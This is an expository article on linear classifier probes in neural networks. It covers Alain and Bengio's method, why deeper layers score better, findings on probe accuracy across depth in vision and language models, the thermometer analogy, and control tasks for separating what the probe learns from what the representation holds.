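# Linear probes as thermometers: what probe accuracy tells us about a neural network's representations

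## What is a linear probe, and what did Alain and Bengio find with it?

A linear probe is a simple linear classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, while keeping the network itself fixed, to find out what is easy to predict from that activity. Suppose a network recognises animals in photographs. A probe on its second layer might tell cats from dogs correctly 60% of the time, and a probe on its tenth layer 90% of the time. This would mean that the layers in between make cats and dogs easier for a linear classifier to separate.

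The general method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who tried it on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers now use probes to rank image models and to look for grammar inside language models. Companies also use them as monitors. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes that check a language model's activity for harmful requests with almost no extra computation.

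The meaning of a probe's score is less settled than this popularity suggests. The probe has to learn its task from examples, just as the network did, so a good score may come partly from the probe's own learning and not only from the network.

### Layers, representations and classifiers

A neural network is a calculation that runs in stages, called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. A typical layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using adjustable numbers called weights, and then applies a simple non-linear step to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Together, the activations for one input form a vector, h, which is the layer's representation of that input. If the layer has 2,048 units, each photograph becomes a point in a 2,048-dimensional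 space.

To train a network, engineers run labelled examples ("cat", "dog") through it, measure the error in its output, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low error on them proves little. Engineers therefore set aside some labelled examples as test data and report the error on those, and the same precaution applies to probes.

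A probe that predicts one of several classes has the form

f_k(h) = softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the representation at layer k, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. Each row of W gives a weighted sum of the activations, and that sum plus the constant is the score of its class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Take three classes with scores 2, 1 and 0. The powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

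The researcher finds good values for W and b by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct class. In the example above, the penalty (with natural logarithms) is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Confident mistakes give a large penalty, and the penalty is zero only when the probe puts all its probability on the correct class.

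The word "linear" refers to Wh + b. A linear classifier can only divide the space of representations with flat boundaries, such as a straight line in two dimensions or a plane in three. It cannot bend a boundary around a cluster or form new combinations such as "this activation is high, unless that one is high too". Two classes are linearly separable when a flat boundary puts them on opposite sides without error.

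### The procedure

With these pieces, the method is short.

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run the labelled examples through it and record the representation at each layer of interest.
3. For every layer, fit a separate W and b on the training examples until the cross-entropy stops falling.
4. Measure each probe's error on examples it has not seen, and compare the errors across layers.

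This procedure does not alter the network. In ordinary training, corrections flow backwards from the output error into every layer, but the software stops a probe's errors from flowing into the network. Alain and Bengio drew the point where a probe attaches with the symbol for a diode, which lets current flow only one way. In one experiment, they built a network of 128 layers, too deep to train by the usual means (in their trials the difficulties began at about 64), and attached a linear classifier at every sixteenth layer. These classifiers had the same formula as probes, but their errors did flow back into the network and helped make it trainable. Probes, unlike these classifiers, only measure the network, and in a later version of the paper Alain and Bengio compared a row of probes to thermometers.

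Researchers can also probe a network partway through training by freezing a copy of it and fitting probes to that copy. Each set of probes is specific to that point in training, because the representations change as the weights change.

Probing is difficult in practice mostly because the networks are large. On the equipment that Alain and Bengio used, ResNet-50, a pre-trained image network, could process about 100 training images a second, whereas the machine could read 6,000 stored representations a second from a hard drive. It was therefore faster to run the images through the network once, save the results and train the probes from disk. The number of activations was harder to deal with. In another network, Inception v3, one of the places they wanted to probe had 426,320 activations, and a probe for a thousand classes would need a thousand weights for each. They settled for 1,000 randomly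 chosen activations at each place. They acknowledged that this favours places with few activations to begin with, and they found no simple way to make it fair.

One reason to use a linear classifier, even though stronger ones exist, is that the cross-entropy of a linear probe is a convex function of W and b. This means roughly that its graph is a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point leads towards the same lowest value, with no poor local minima to get stuck in. The training of a deep network comes with no such guarantee. This makes the probe more useful as a measuring device, because two laboratories with the same network and the same data should get the same probe error, regardless of where they start the fitting. The guarantee weakens a little in practice. In one experiment, Alain and Bengio stopped the fitting early to keep the probes from memorising their training examples,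 so the result also depended partly on the stopping rule.

The other reason is the network's own design. A network that sorts images into classes normally ends with a layer of this form, softmax(Wh + b), and all the earlier layers prepare the data for what Alain and Bengio called "a boring linear classifier". A linear probe at layer k therefore measures how far that preparation has got, by showing how well the network would do if its last step came right after layer k. Other people had suggested several times that they use probes with hidden layers. Alain and Bengio considered this but thought it premature, since training such probes is no longer a convex problem.

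### Why deeper layers can score better without holding more information

In the original paper, Alain and Bengio start by using information theory to ask how much information about the label each layer adds, and they answer "technically, none".

The argument needs two quantities. The entropy of a label Y,

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the input. For a yes-or-no label with even odds it is 1 bit, and for a thousand equally common classes it is just under 10 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once X is known. The difference between them is the mutual information,

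I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

the number of bits that X reveals about Y. This definition takes no account of effort. It describes what X reveals to an observer with unlimited computing power, who can work out any consequence of X however deeply it lies buried.

Now consider such an observer in front of a layered network. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before it and from nothing else that bears on the label. An observer who holds the representation h₁ can run the next layer for themselves and obtain h₂. Having h₁ is therefore never worse than having h₂, and the same holds all the way along:

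I(X;Y) ≥ I(h₁;Y) ≥ I(h₂;Y) ≥ …

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds even if some layers add random noise. Processing can destroy information about the label but cannot create any that was not in the input.

Yet probes on deeper layers do better, often by a wide margin. This apparent paradox motivated the method, and it is resolved by considering what the probe can compute. Suppose points are scattered on a sheet of paper, with red points inside a circle around the centre and blue points outside it. No straight line separates red from blue, so a linear probe on the two coordinates x₁ and x₂ does poorly. Now add a layer that computes only x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the centre. A linear probe on that number can separate the colours perfectly with a threshold. The layer's output holds less information about the points than the coordinates did, because it discards each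 point's direction from the centre. It still holds all the information about colour, in a form that a linear probe can use.

Alain and Bengio used a picture of a lion to show that the same information can be easier or harder to use depending on its form. In a figure captioned "Computational convenience matters", they printed part of an image file as a hex dump (the file's raw bytes written as digits and letters) next to the picture it encodes. By Shannon's measure, the dump contains at least as much information about whether a lion is present as the picture does. But a person on the savannah deciding whether to run could not extract that information from the dump in time.

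They concluded that a deep network distils computationally useful representations from data that already contained the answer. To study layers, they therefore set entropy aside and proposed equating information with "immediate suitability for a linear classifier". Later researchers developed this idea into a mathematical theory of usable information. Its drawback is that suitability for a linear classifier depends on a choice of classifier that researchers have to justify, whereas mutual information depends only on the representation and the label.

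The data processing inequality also sets no lower bound on a linear probe's error and doesn't determine how that error changes with depth. The error could fall, rise, or fluctuate, and only experiments could show which.

### The experiments

The first version of the paper, in 2016, contained only small demonstrations. One used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter all over an image) and two ordinary ones. After the network was trained, the probes' test error fell at every step through it, with one minor exception. The probes had done surprisingly well even on the untrained network. Alain and Bengio had hoped to show the same for Inception v3, a large network from Google, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained it for two to three weeks and saved a copy every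 hour, then realised that fitting some twenty probes to each copy was infeasible.

Alain and Bengio (2017), in the version listed for a 2017 conference, report results for Inception v3 and for ResNet-50, a widely used network from Microsoft. Each of ResNet-50's successive blocks computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. Alain and Bengio took a copy of ResNet-50 that others had trained on ImageNet and fitted probes from the input to the last block. The probe on the raw pixels had an error of 0.99, so it got about one image in a hundred right, some ten times better than guessing blindly among a thousand categories. The error fell to 0.31 at the last block, and the published table shows only one increase along the way, from 0.76 to 0.77.

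The curve bears on whether the many blocks in networks of this design each contribute a little or a few contribute most. For the ImageNet categories, at least, there is no single point in the network where a linear classifier suddenly starts to work.

For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio coloured a diagram of the network by probe error, from red for high to green and blue for low. After two weeks of training, the colours changed smoothly from one end of the network to the other, a progression they described as almost perfectly monotonic (never reversing direction). Each probe used only 1,000 random activations, so the exact error at any one place is less reliable than the overall trend. Inception v3 also has a side branch, which its designers added to help with training, and the probes showed it slightly ahead of the main output early in training.

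In a third experiment, Alain and Bengio returned to their untrainable network of 128 layers, with 128 units in each, and added a skip connection that carried the raw input directly to layer 64. With this connection, ordinary training succeeded. They expected the network to learn to use its second half first, and were curious whether it would later use the first half too. Probes along the first half found no useful signal, however long training went on, and the probes' error fell only after the point where the skip connection rejoined the network. The first 64 layers contributed nothing useful, even though their weights were not zero and the training loss looked healthy.

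This is perhaps the most persuasive use of probes in the paper, because the diagnosis relies only on a large difference in probe error between neighbouring parts of one network, all measured the same way. It doesn't require knowing whether an error of 0.31 is good or bad in absolute terms. The probes also revealed something that neither the loss nor the final accuracy could show.

### Does accuracy keep rising with depth?

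Alain and Bengio observed across these experiments that "the level of linear separability increases monotonically as we go to deeper layers". They regarded this as an indirect consequence of training, which requires linear separability only at the last layer, and thought it deserved deeper investigation. It turned out to matter that the networks were all image classifiers and that the probes all predicted the same labels the networks had been trained on.

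The finding holds when both conditions are met. A thesis on the geometry of representations, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), repeated the measurement on ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, with 300 of the ImageNet categories. Probe accuracy rose through almost the whole network and peaked at the end. For the coarser distinction between animals and objects, accuracy levelled off earlier, at about layer 124.

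Probe accuracy can level off much sooner than that. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In a 19-layer network, a probe on the seventh layer already had 95 per cent of the final accuracy. The later layers, which the researchers named the tunnel, added almost nothing for those ten classes but compressed the representations into far fewer dimensions, roughly as many as there were classes. When the researchers fitted new probes for ten classes from a different image set, accuracy peaked around the entrance of the tunnel and then fell. So probe accuracy does not always improve with depth, even in an ordinary image classifier, when the probe's classes differ from those the network was trained on.

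It was unclear how general this was, because CIFAR images are tiny and ten classes are few. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) fitted 8,604 probes to 64 networks they had trained under varying conditions. On unfamiliar image sets, 39 of the networks lost more than a fifth of their best probe accuracy by the next-to-last layer, while four lost almost none. More classes, larger images and more varied training pictures all reduced the drop. Most of the popular networks trained on the full ImageNet collection didn't show this drop. The exception was ResNet-50, the same design that had supplied the cleanest curve in the original paper. Its probe accuracy can rise through the final layer on ImageNet's categories and still fall in later layers on other image sets.

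Language models depart further from the pattern. Most are trained on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, but researchers probe them for something else, such as a text's topic or sentiment. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) scored every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains between 2 and 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Some of those tasks involve clustering or ranking texts, without a trained probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far to use only linear probes, with more than 144,000 on vision and language models. Across nine language models from three families and 24 classification tasks,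 the best place to probe was between 50 and 70 per cent of the way through the model.

The effect can be small. These models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a vector called the residual stream and passes it on to the next. When Odonnat and colleagues probed this stream at 60 per cent of the depth, the probes scored higher than those on the final layer in eight of the nine models, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. In the smallest Llama model, they scored 1.1 points lower. The gains were larger, at 2.0 to 3.5 points, when the researchers probed a rescaled copy of the stream from inside the layer at the same depth. So probes on the middle layers often score best, but their lead over the last layer can be slim and depends on which vector inside the layer the researcher probes.

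Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, compared two ways of reading the same layers of a language model. Linear probes for multiple-choice questions and sentence classification, such as sentiment or topic, were most accurate between 25 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. When the researchers instead applied the model's own final step to intermediate layers, next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. On one set of science questions, where they measured both, the probes did best in the middle layers, while the accuracy of the model's own answers stayed flat for about the first half of the network and then rose until the end. On their account, the last layers turn a general summary of the text into a specific next word, so probes that rely on the summary do worse there.

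If that is right, the old pattern should return when the probe's label is the next token itself. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, report something close to it. They fitted a linear regression at every layer to predict the next token and found that the unexplained part of the variance shrinks by about the same factor from each layer to the next,

PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR_1,

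where PR_l is the fraction left unexplained at layer l and ρ is slightly below 1. The fit to this rule is very tight across a dozen or more models. Its substance is thinner than it looks. The regression predicts the token's index number in the model's vocabulary, which is close to an arbitrary serial number, and for the early model GPT-1 the factor is about 0.993, so that its twelve layers together remove only some 7 per cent of the unexplained variance. Still, the direction is clear, and the comparisons point the same way. In models that had trained on a different task, filling in missing words, the rule failed for the next token and reappeared, with some noise, for the missing ones (a third model of a different design, T5, did not follow it even on its own task). And while the next token became easier to predict with depth, the current token became harder.

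Probe scores can therefore change with depth in different ways for different labels, even within a single network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probes a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, layer by layer for five labels. Probes that separate refusals to answer from wrong answers improve up to the deepest layer. Probes that predict whether an answer is correct do best in the middle layers. For correctness on obscure questions, the scores differ too little between layers to identify a meaningful best one.

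*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the view that the middle of a language model is its strongest part. It reports a valley at 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, where representations follow a text's wording more than its meaning, and finds clean separation by meaning only in later layers. It is unclear how far this contradicts the other results. Texts on the same topic share vocabulary, so a topic classifier can use wording, and a layer that mainly represents wording could do well on a topic test but badly on a test of meaning.

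The evidence from image models is mixed. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose strictly towards the final layers in four vision transformers but peaked in the middle of a fifth. The fifth was autoregressive, meaning it was trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. They concluded that autoregressive training produces the peak. It cannot fully explain the peak, because in their own language experiments the middle layers were also best in BERT, which is trained to predict missing words. Odonnat and colleagues also found that middle layers did best in non-autoregressive vision models on images far from the training photographs, such as quick line drawings. The best layer came earlier as they corrupted the test images more heavily.

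They also ran the test that comes closest to isolating the cause. They probed a trained vision model on image sets that differed considerably from its training data, and accuracy rose and then fell with depth. Then they trained the same model further on those images and labels and probed it again. This time accuracy kept rising up to the final layers, as it had in ResNet-50.

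## In what respects is a probe like a thermometer?

In the November 2018 version of their paper, Alain and Bengio suggested that readers think of probes as "thermometers used to measure the temperature simultaneously at many different ...". The comparison does not appear in two versions from October 2016 or in the manuscript for the 2017 conference. Alain and Bengio also described probes as "measuring instruments" with trainable parameters of their own, which they considered acceptable as long as the probes do not influence the network.

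A good thermometer barely changes the temperature around it, and a probe disturbs what it measures even less. But a probe is worse than a thermometer at working the same way everywhere, measuring something that exists independently of the instrument, and agreeing with other good instruments. A manufacturer calibrates a kitchen thermometer once and it then works in any pot, whereas researchers fit a probe to the same layer they want to measure.

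### Leaving the network undisturbed

A cold thermometer in a small cup of tea takes some heat from the tea, so it reads slightly too low. A probe does not change the activations it measures, because the network computes them as usual and the probe works on a copy.

A probe can disturb the network only while the probe is being trained. Its error depends on its own W and b and on the representation h, which depends on all the earlier weights in the network. By default, training therefore adjusts those weights too, to reduce the probe's error. In the software library TensorFlow, the stop_gradient instruction prevents this by treating h as a fixed list of numbers when computing the gradient, which the software uses to correct each weight. Alain and Bengio mention this instruction and the alternative of managing the probe's weights separately from the network's.

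They also suggested an experiment that would deliberately break the rule by training a network so that some of its layers become less useful to linear classifiers. They noted that the classifiers would then no longer be "non-invasive probes".

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when measuring a network changes it. They used networks that learn to predict the next state of a physical system from its earlier states, and asked whether quantities such as force or energy could be predicted from the networks' activations. They compared probing with fine-tuning, which trains the network further, changing its weights, until it outputs the quantity directly.

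The most detailed test used a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on the paths of orbiting bodies. The quantity to predict was the gravitational force at each point of the path. Each method was scored on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the range of the training data, by the correlation between its predictions and the true force. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in step.

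| Method | Do the network's weights change? | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | No | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on a late layer | No | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| MLP probe | No | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Separate linear probe for every time step | No | 0.96 | 12.1 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | Yes | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | Yes | 0.05 | 81.5 |

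The linear probe shows that the original network held useful information about force, although the fine-tuned network's score alone would suggest that it held none. Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the later layers, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by about 10 per cent and the activations no longer resembled the old ones. Among the neurons whose weights had changed most, the correlation with speed and with distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with the star's mass held steady. They call this erasure, which is a strong word for a drop of that size, but the force depends heavily on distance because it weakens with the square of the distance.

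Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks had never learned to predict the next state well, and a linear probe for internal energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the average error from 140 to 18 per cent. The network learned about energy during fine-tuning, so the higher score did not measure what it had learned before.

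These results support the rule against changing the network, with two caveats. The examples used to fine-tune the orbital network all had stars of the same mass, whereas the original training covered a wide range of masses, so a more varied set might have done less harm. In a simulation of turbulent gas, full fine-tuning did only slightly worse than the linear probe, scoring 0.81 against 0.83.

Internò and colleagues also count MLP probes among the invasive methods, but their evidence does not support this. Their MLP probe worked on frozen activations, so it could not have altered them. It did about as well as the linear probe on the orbits. On the exploding stars it reached a correlation of 0.48, more than twice the linear probe's, and it may well have learned part of the task itself. That would be a fault in the probe, but it would not change the activations being measured.

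### A new instrument for every layer

One thermometer can be used to compare all the rooms of a house, but in most networks one probe can't be used to compare all the layers. Two layers often have different numbers of activations, so a W that fits one does not fit the other. Even when the numbers match, the seventh activation in one layer may be unrelated to the seventh in the next. Each layer therefore gets its own W and b, and only the formula, the loss and the labelled examples stay the same. This is like building a new thermometer for each room and adjusting it there until it works as well as it can.

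The orbital test gives some idea of how much such adjustment can add. The direction of the force changes as the planet moves, and a separate linear probe for each time step can adjust to that change. Using separate probes roughly halved the average error compared with a single linear probe. Internò and colleagues still required one W for all time steps, because a probe that adapts to each step may supply some of the physics itself. The same concern applies in principle to probes that adapt to each layer.

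In one special case, the instrument is truly fixed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the language model's own final step, unchanged, to the intermediate layers. But that step yields only the model's own output, so it can't help a researcher who wants to know about anything else.

Probes refitted at each layer can also differ in size. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the output of one filter) over all positions in the image, which left 256 numbers at the early blocks and 2,048 at the last ones. With a thousand categories, the probes had about a quarter of a million weights at the early blocks and about two million at the last ones. Some of the improvement with depth might therefore come from bigger probes.

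The table of errors suggests that most of the fall in error does not come from larger probes. Across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each, the error fell from 0.77 to 0.51 while the probe stayed the same size. At two of the three places where the number of channels doubled, the error hardly changed. At the third it fell from 0.51 to 0.41, the largest single step in the network, and the larger probe may have helped there. The error of 0.99 at the input is harder to interpret. If the same averaging was applied to the photograph, it left only three numbers, the average red, green and blue, and no classifier could do much with those. The error at the input would then reflect the averaging at least as much as the pixels.

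For Inception v3 they instead gave every probe 1,000 activations. This created the opposite problem, because the probe received a quarter of the activations at a place with about 4,000 and only about one in 426 at the largest place. They pointed out that 13 of the 17 places had more than 100,000 activations, so most of the comparisons were roughly fair. Activations are not interchangeable, whereas a thermometer can sample any part of a well-mixed room because the air is about equally warm throughout.

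### What plays the part of temperature?

Early makers of thermometers could not define temperature without mentioning thermometers, as physicists now can, and users of probes have a similar difficulty. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, compares three thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three show 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury thermometer shows 50, the alcohol thermometer shows 44 and the water thermometer 26.

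A scientist who wants to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms must compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning laws of nature). A scientist who wants to know a quantity X but can observe only Y needs a law that connects them, and cannot test that law without values of X.

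In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same kind agree with each other when their construction varied. Mercury thermometers did not meet this requirement. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354 °C. Air thermometers did meet it, since filling them with air of different densities changed the readings by no more than about 0.3 degrees. Granados Mateo emphasises in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but did not prove it was correct. The proof, so far as there is one, came gradually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang argues that the concept of temperature and the instruments for measuring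 it improved together, with each round of corrections building on the one before.

What, then, does a linear probe measure? The most careful answer is the lowest average cross-entropy that any linear classifier could reach with these labels at this layer:

L*_k = min over W and b of E[−log p(y | h_k)],

where E is the average over all the inputs of interest and p is, as before, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. This number exists whether or not anyone has fitted a probe, and a fitted probe estimates it from a limited set of examples. To that extent the quantity is independent of the instrument. But the words "linear classifier" are part of the definition. An MLP probe estimates a different minimum, taken over a larger family of functions.

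In the old debate about temperature, operationalists held that each type of thermometer defines its own standard, so mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature are two different quantities. Likewise, a linear probe and an MLP probe with different scores do not contradict each other, because each measures what its own family of probes can decode. This position is consistent, and I think it is the only one that the mathematics supports without further argument. However, it implies that the statement "this layer contains information about X" is incomplete unless it names the probe family.

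Probe error is also a weaker scale than degrees Celsius, where equal differences mean equal differences in temperature. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell by 0.10 between the input and the second block, and by 0.10 between the third-last block and the last, but the representation didn't necessarily change by the same amount in both cases. The Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 without equal steps, may be a closer parallel.

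### When instruments disagree

The usual way to think about two thermometers is to treat both readings as imperfect signs of one hidden temperature. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, gives this as an example of a measurement model:

x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁ and x₂ = w₂τ + ε₂.

Here τ is the true temperature, x₁ and x₂ are the readings, w₁ and w₂ describe how strongly each instrument responds, and ε₁ and ε₂ are independent errors. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, the readings differ only by chance. If they are unequal, the gap between the readings changes with the temperature, and recalibration can remove it. A gap that depends on the temperature in some other way, and remains after recalibration, suggests that the instruments are responding to different things.

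Learned instruments can disagree like this even when they are equally accurate. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) calls a learned measurement stable if all acceptable versions of the model give about the same value for the same observation. Acceptable versions differ only in ways that were not supposed to matter, such as retraining or a different set of sensors.

To show that ordinary tests can miss a failure of stability, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer the temperature from the readings of an air-quality station. Both models used two measures of humidity, and each also used two chemical sensors that the other did not. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60 per cent of the recordings and tested them on the last 20 per cent, leaving a gap in which the sensors could drift. The two models had similar errors and similarly reliable uncertainty estimates, and they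 got worse at a similar rate with noise added to the inputs. Yet the difference between their predictions varied systematically with the true temperature.

The demonstration uses one dataset and sensors chosen for the purpose, so it shows that the problem can occur, not how often it does. The analysis also compares raw predictions, without checking whether a simple recalibration would have made the models agree. Neither limitation affects the basic point that equally accurate models can make different predictions, which follows from arithmetic. Suppose two probes classify sentences as positive or negative, and each is right on 900 of 1,000 test sentences, an accuracy of 90 per cent. They never disagree if they make the same 100 mistakes, but they disagree on 200 sentences if they have no mistakes in common.

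The Inception v3 probes could have varied in this way because each used a random subset of activations. At the largest point probed in the network, two independently chosen subsets would share only two or three activations on average, far less overlap than between Žliobaitė's two sets of sensors. Alain and Bengio made the random choice once and kept the same activations throughout. Using every activation removes this source of variation, but probes trained on different examples can still give different results.

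How much Žliobaitė's objection matters depends on what counts as the reading. In the original experiments, the reading was the error rate for each layer, so two probes with the same error rate gave the same reading even if they classified many individual photographs differently. For a monitor that flags individual requests to a language model, the reading is the probe's classification of each request. Two equally accurate probes could then flag requests from quite different people, so the objection applies fully.

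### From the network's own labels to any property

The first probes predicted the same categories that the networks had learned to predict. The network's own error therefore served as something like a fixed point on a thermometer, because a probe near the last layer should have a similar error. Alain and Bengio plotted the two errors together for ResNet-50. A probe's score was also fairly easy to interpret as a sign of how much of the network's processing remained after that layer.

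In a short passage on other uses, the 2018 version says that probes could predict different labels. Alain and Bengio wrote that placing probes at many layers was essentially a way to ask whether a part of the network holds "any information about" a given factor, whose name they left blank. The factor can be anything for which a researcher has labelled examples, such as the grammatical role of a word, the truth of a sentence, or the force on a planet, which was never a label in the orbital network's training.

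This is a different question, even though the procedure is the same. The network usually has no final layer that predicts the factor and could serve as a check. The word "information" also suggests mutual information, which the same paper had set aside and which a linear probe does not measure.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals by species, and a probe on its fifth layer predicts with 85 per cent accuracy whether a photograph was taken outdoors. The network may have developed a feature for outdoor scenes, perhaps because some animals live in houses. Or the layer may retain enough colour and texture for the probe to infer the answer from thousands of activations, such as those that respond to blue near the top of the picture. A researcher who probes for species only to see how close the layer is to the final answer doesn't need to know whether the network has a dedicated feature.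 Researchers who probe for "outdoors" usually do want to know this, and most of the later disputes about probes concern scores for properties that, like this one, the network wasn't trained to predict.

Alain and Bengio were aware of an extreme version of the problem. Other researchers had recently shown that very large networks can memorise random labels for the ImageNet photographs, and Alain and Bengio wrote that a probe that merely memorised its examples would make the measurements "entirely meaningless". They recommended giving the probe fewer activations, which makes memorising harder. But we still can't tell how much of a good score on new examples is due to the probe's own learning.

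## Does a high score come from the representation or from the probe?

A test set exposes the kind of memorising that Alain and Bengio warned about, but in language tasks a probe can also memorise in a way that a test set does not expose. Suppose a probe must tag each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur in the training sentences. If the probe can recognise "table" from its representation, and learns that the usual answer for "table" is "noun", it will also be right about most occurrences of "table" in the test sentences. The probe only needs the network to provide a way to recognise the word.

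In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how to tell a probe that learns the task itself from one that reads grammar out of the representation. If a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn from it anything that a classifier could learn from the sentence itself. The probe could then reach a high accuracy even if the network had done no work towards the task, so accuracy alone can't separate the network's contribution from the probe's. An accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, makes the same point by noting that engineers can train a classifier on a camera's pictures without anyone concluding that the camera has learned to classify images.

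Hewitt and Liang quoted the thermometer comparison but suggested thinking of probes as "craftspeople" instead, whose results depend on both their materials and their skill. To find out what a probe can do by itself, they gave it a second task that it could solve only by memorising.

### Building a control task

The recipe distinguishes a word type, such as "run" in general, from its tokens, which are the individual occurrences of "run" in the text.

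1. List every word type in the collection of sentences.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, from the same set of tags as the real task and with about the same frequencies.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same representations, with the random tags as labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

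In a collection with only two sentences, "the dogs run" and "the long run", the random draw might give "verb" to "the", "determiner" to "dogs", "adjective" to "run" and "noun" to "long".

| | the | dogs | run | the | long | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | adjective | noun |
| Control tag | verb | determiner | adjective | verb | noun | adjective |

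The real tag of "run" changes with the context, but its control tag is always "adjective". Nothing in English suggests that "run" should be an adjective, so no network could have learned the control tags in advance. The probe has to recognise each word and remember its control tag.

Suppose that two probes each tag 18 of 20 test words correctly on the real task, an accuracy of 90 per cent. On the control task, one gets 12 right (60 per cent) and the other 17 (85 per cent), so their selectivities are 30 and 5 percentage points. The second probe can memorise so well that memory might explain its real score too, which is less plausible for the first. Neither probe is guaranteed to get all 20 control tags right, because some test words may not occur in the training sentences. If "cats" is one of them, a probe can only guess its control tag, but it might tag "cats" correctly on the real task because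 the word's representation is much like that of "dogs".

Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only option, but how much it memorised on the real task remains unknown. A selectivity of 30 therefore does not mean that the network accounts for 30 of the 90 points.

### What the probes on ELMo could memorise

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. Most of their probes read the first of ELMo's two contextual layers. Their sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-checked grammatical annotation and 45 part-of-speech tags. They used 39,832 sentences for training.

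They also used a harder task, dependency edges, in which the probe must find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dogs run", the head of "dogs" is "run". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a random tag could not serve as the control. Instead, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. Since this task concerns pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair with a weighted sum of products, each multiplying an activation of one word by an activation of the other.

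The table gives accuracies in per cent. The MLP probes in it have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless it gives another number.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | Linear, squeezed to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
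| Tags | MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Heads | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | MLP with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Heads | MLP with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The standard linear and MLP probes score almost the same on real tags, but the MLP scores more than 20 points higher on random tags. The MLP's 97.3 per cent on real tags is therefore little evidence on its own that ELMo encodes grammar, because the same probe can learn arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary. The linear probe gives better evidence, although it also memorises a lot for such a simple classifier, scoring 71.2 per cent on random tags.

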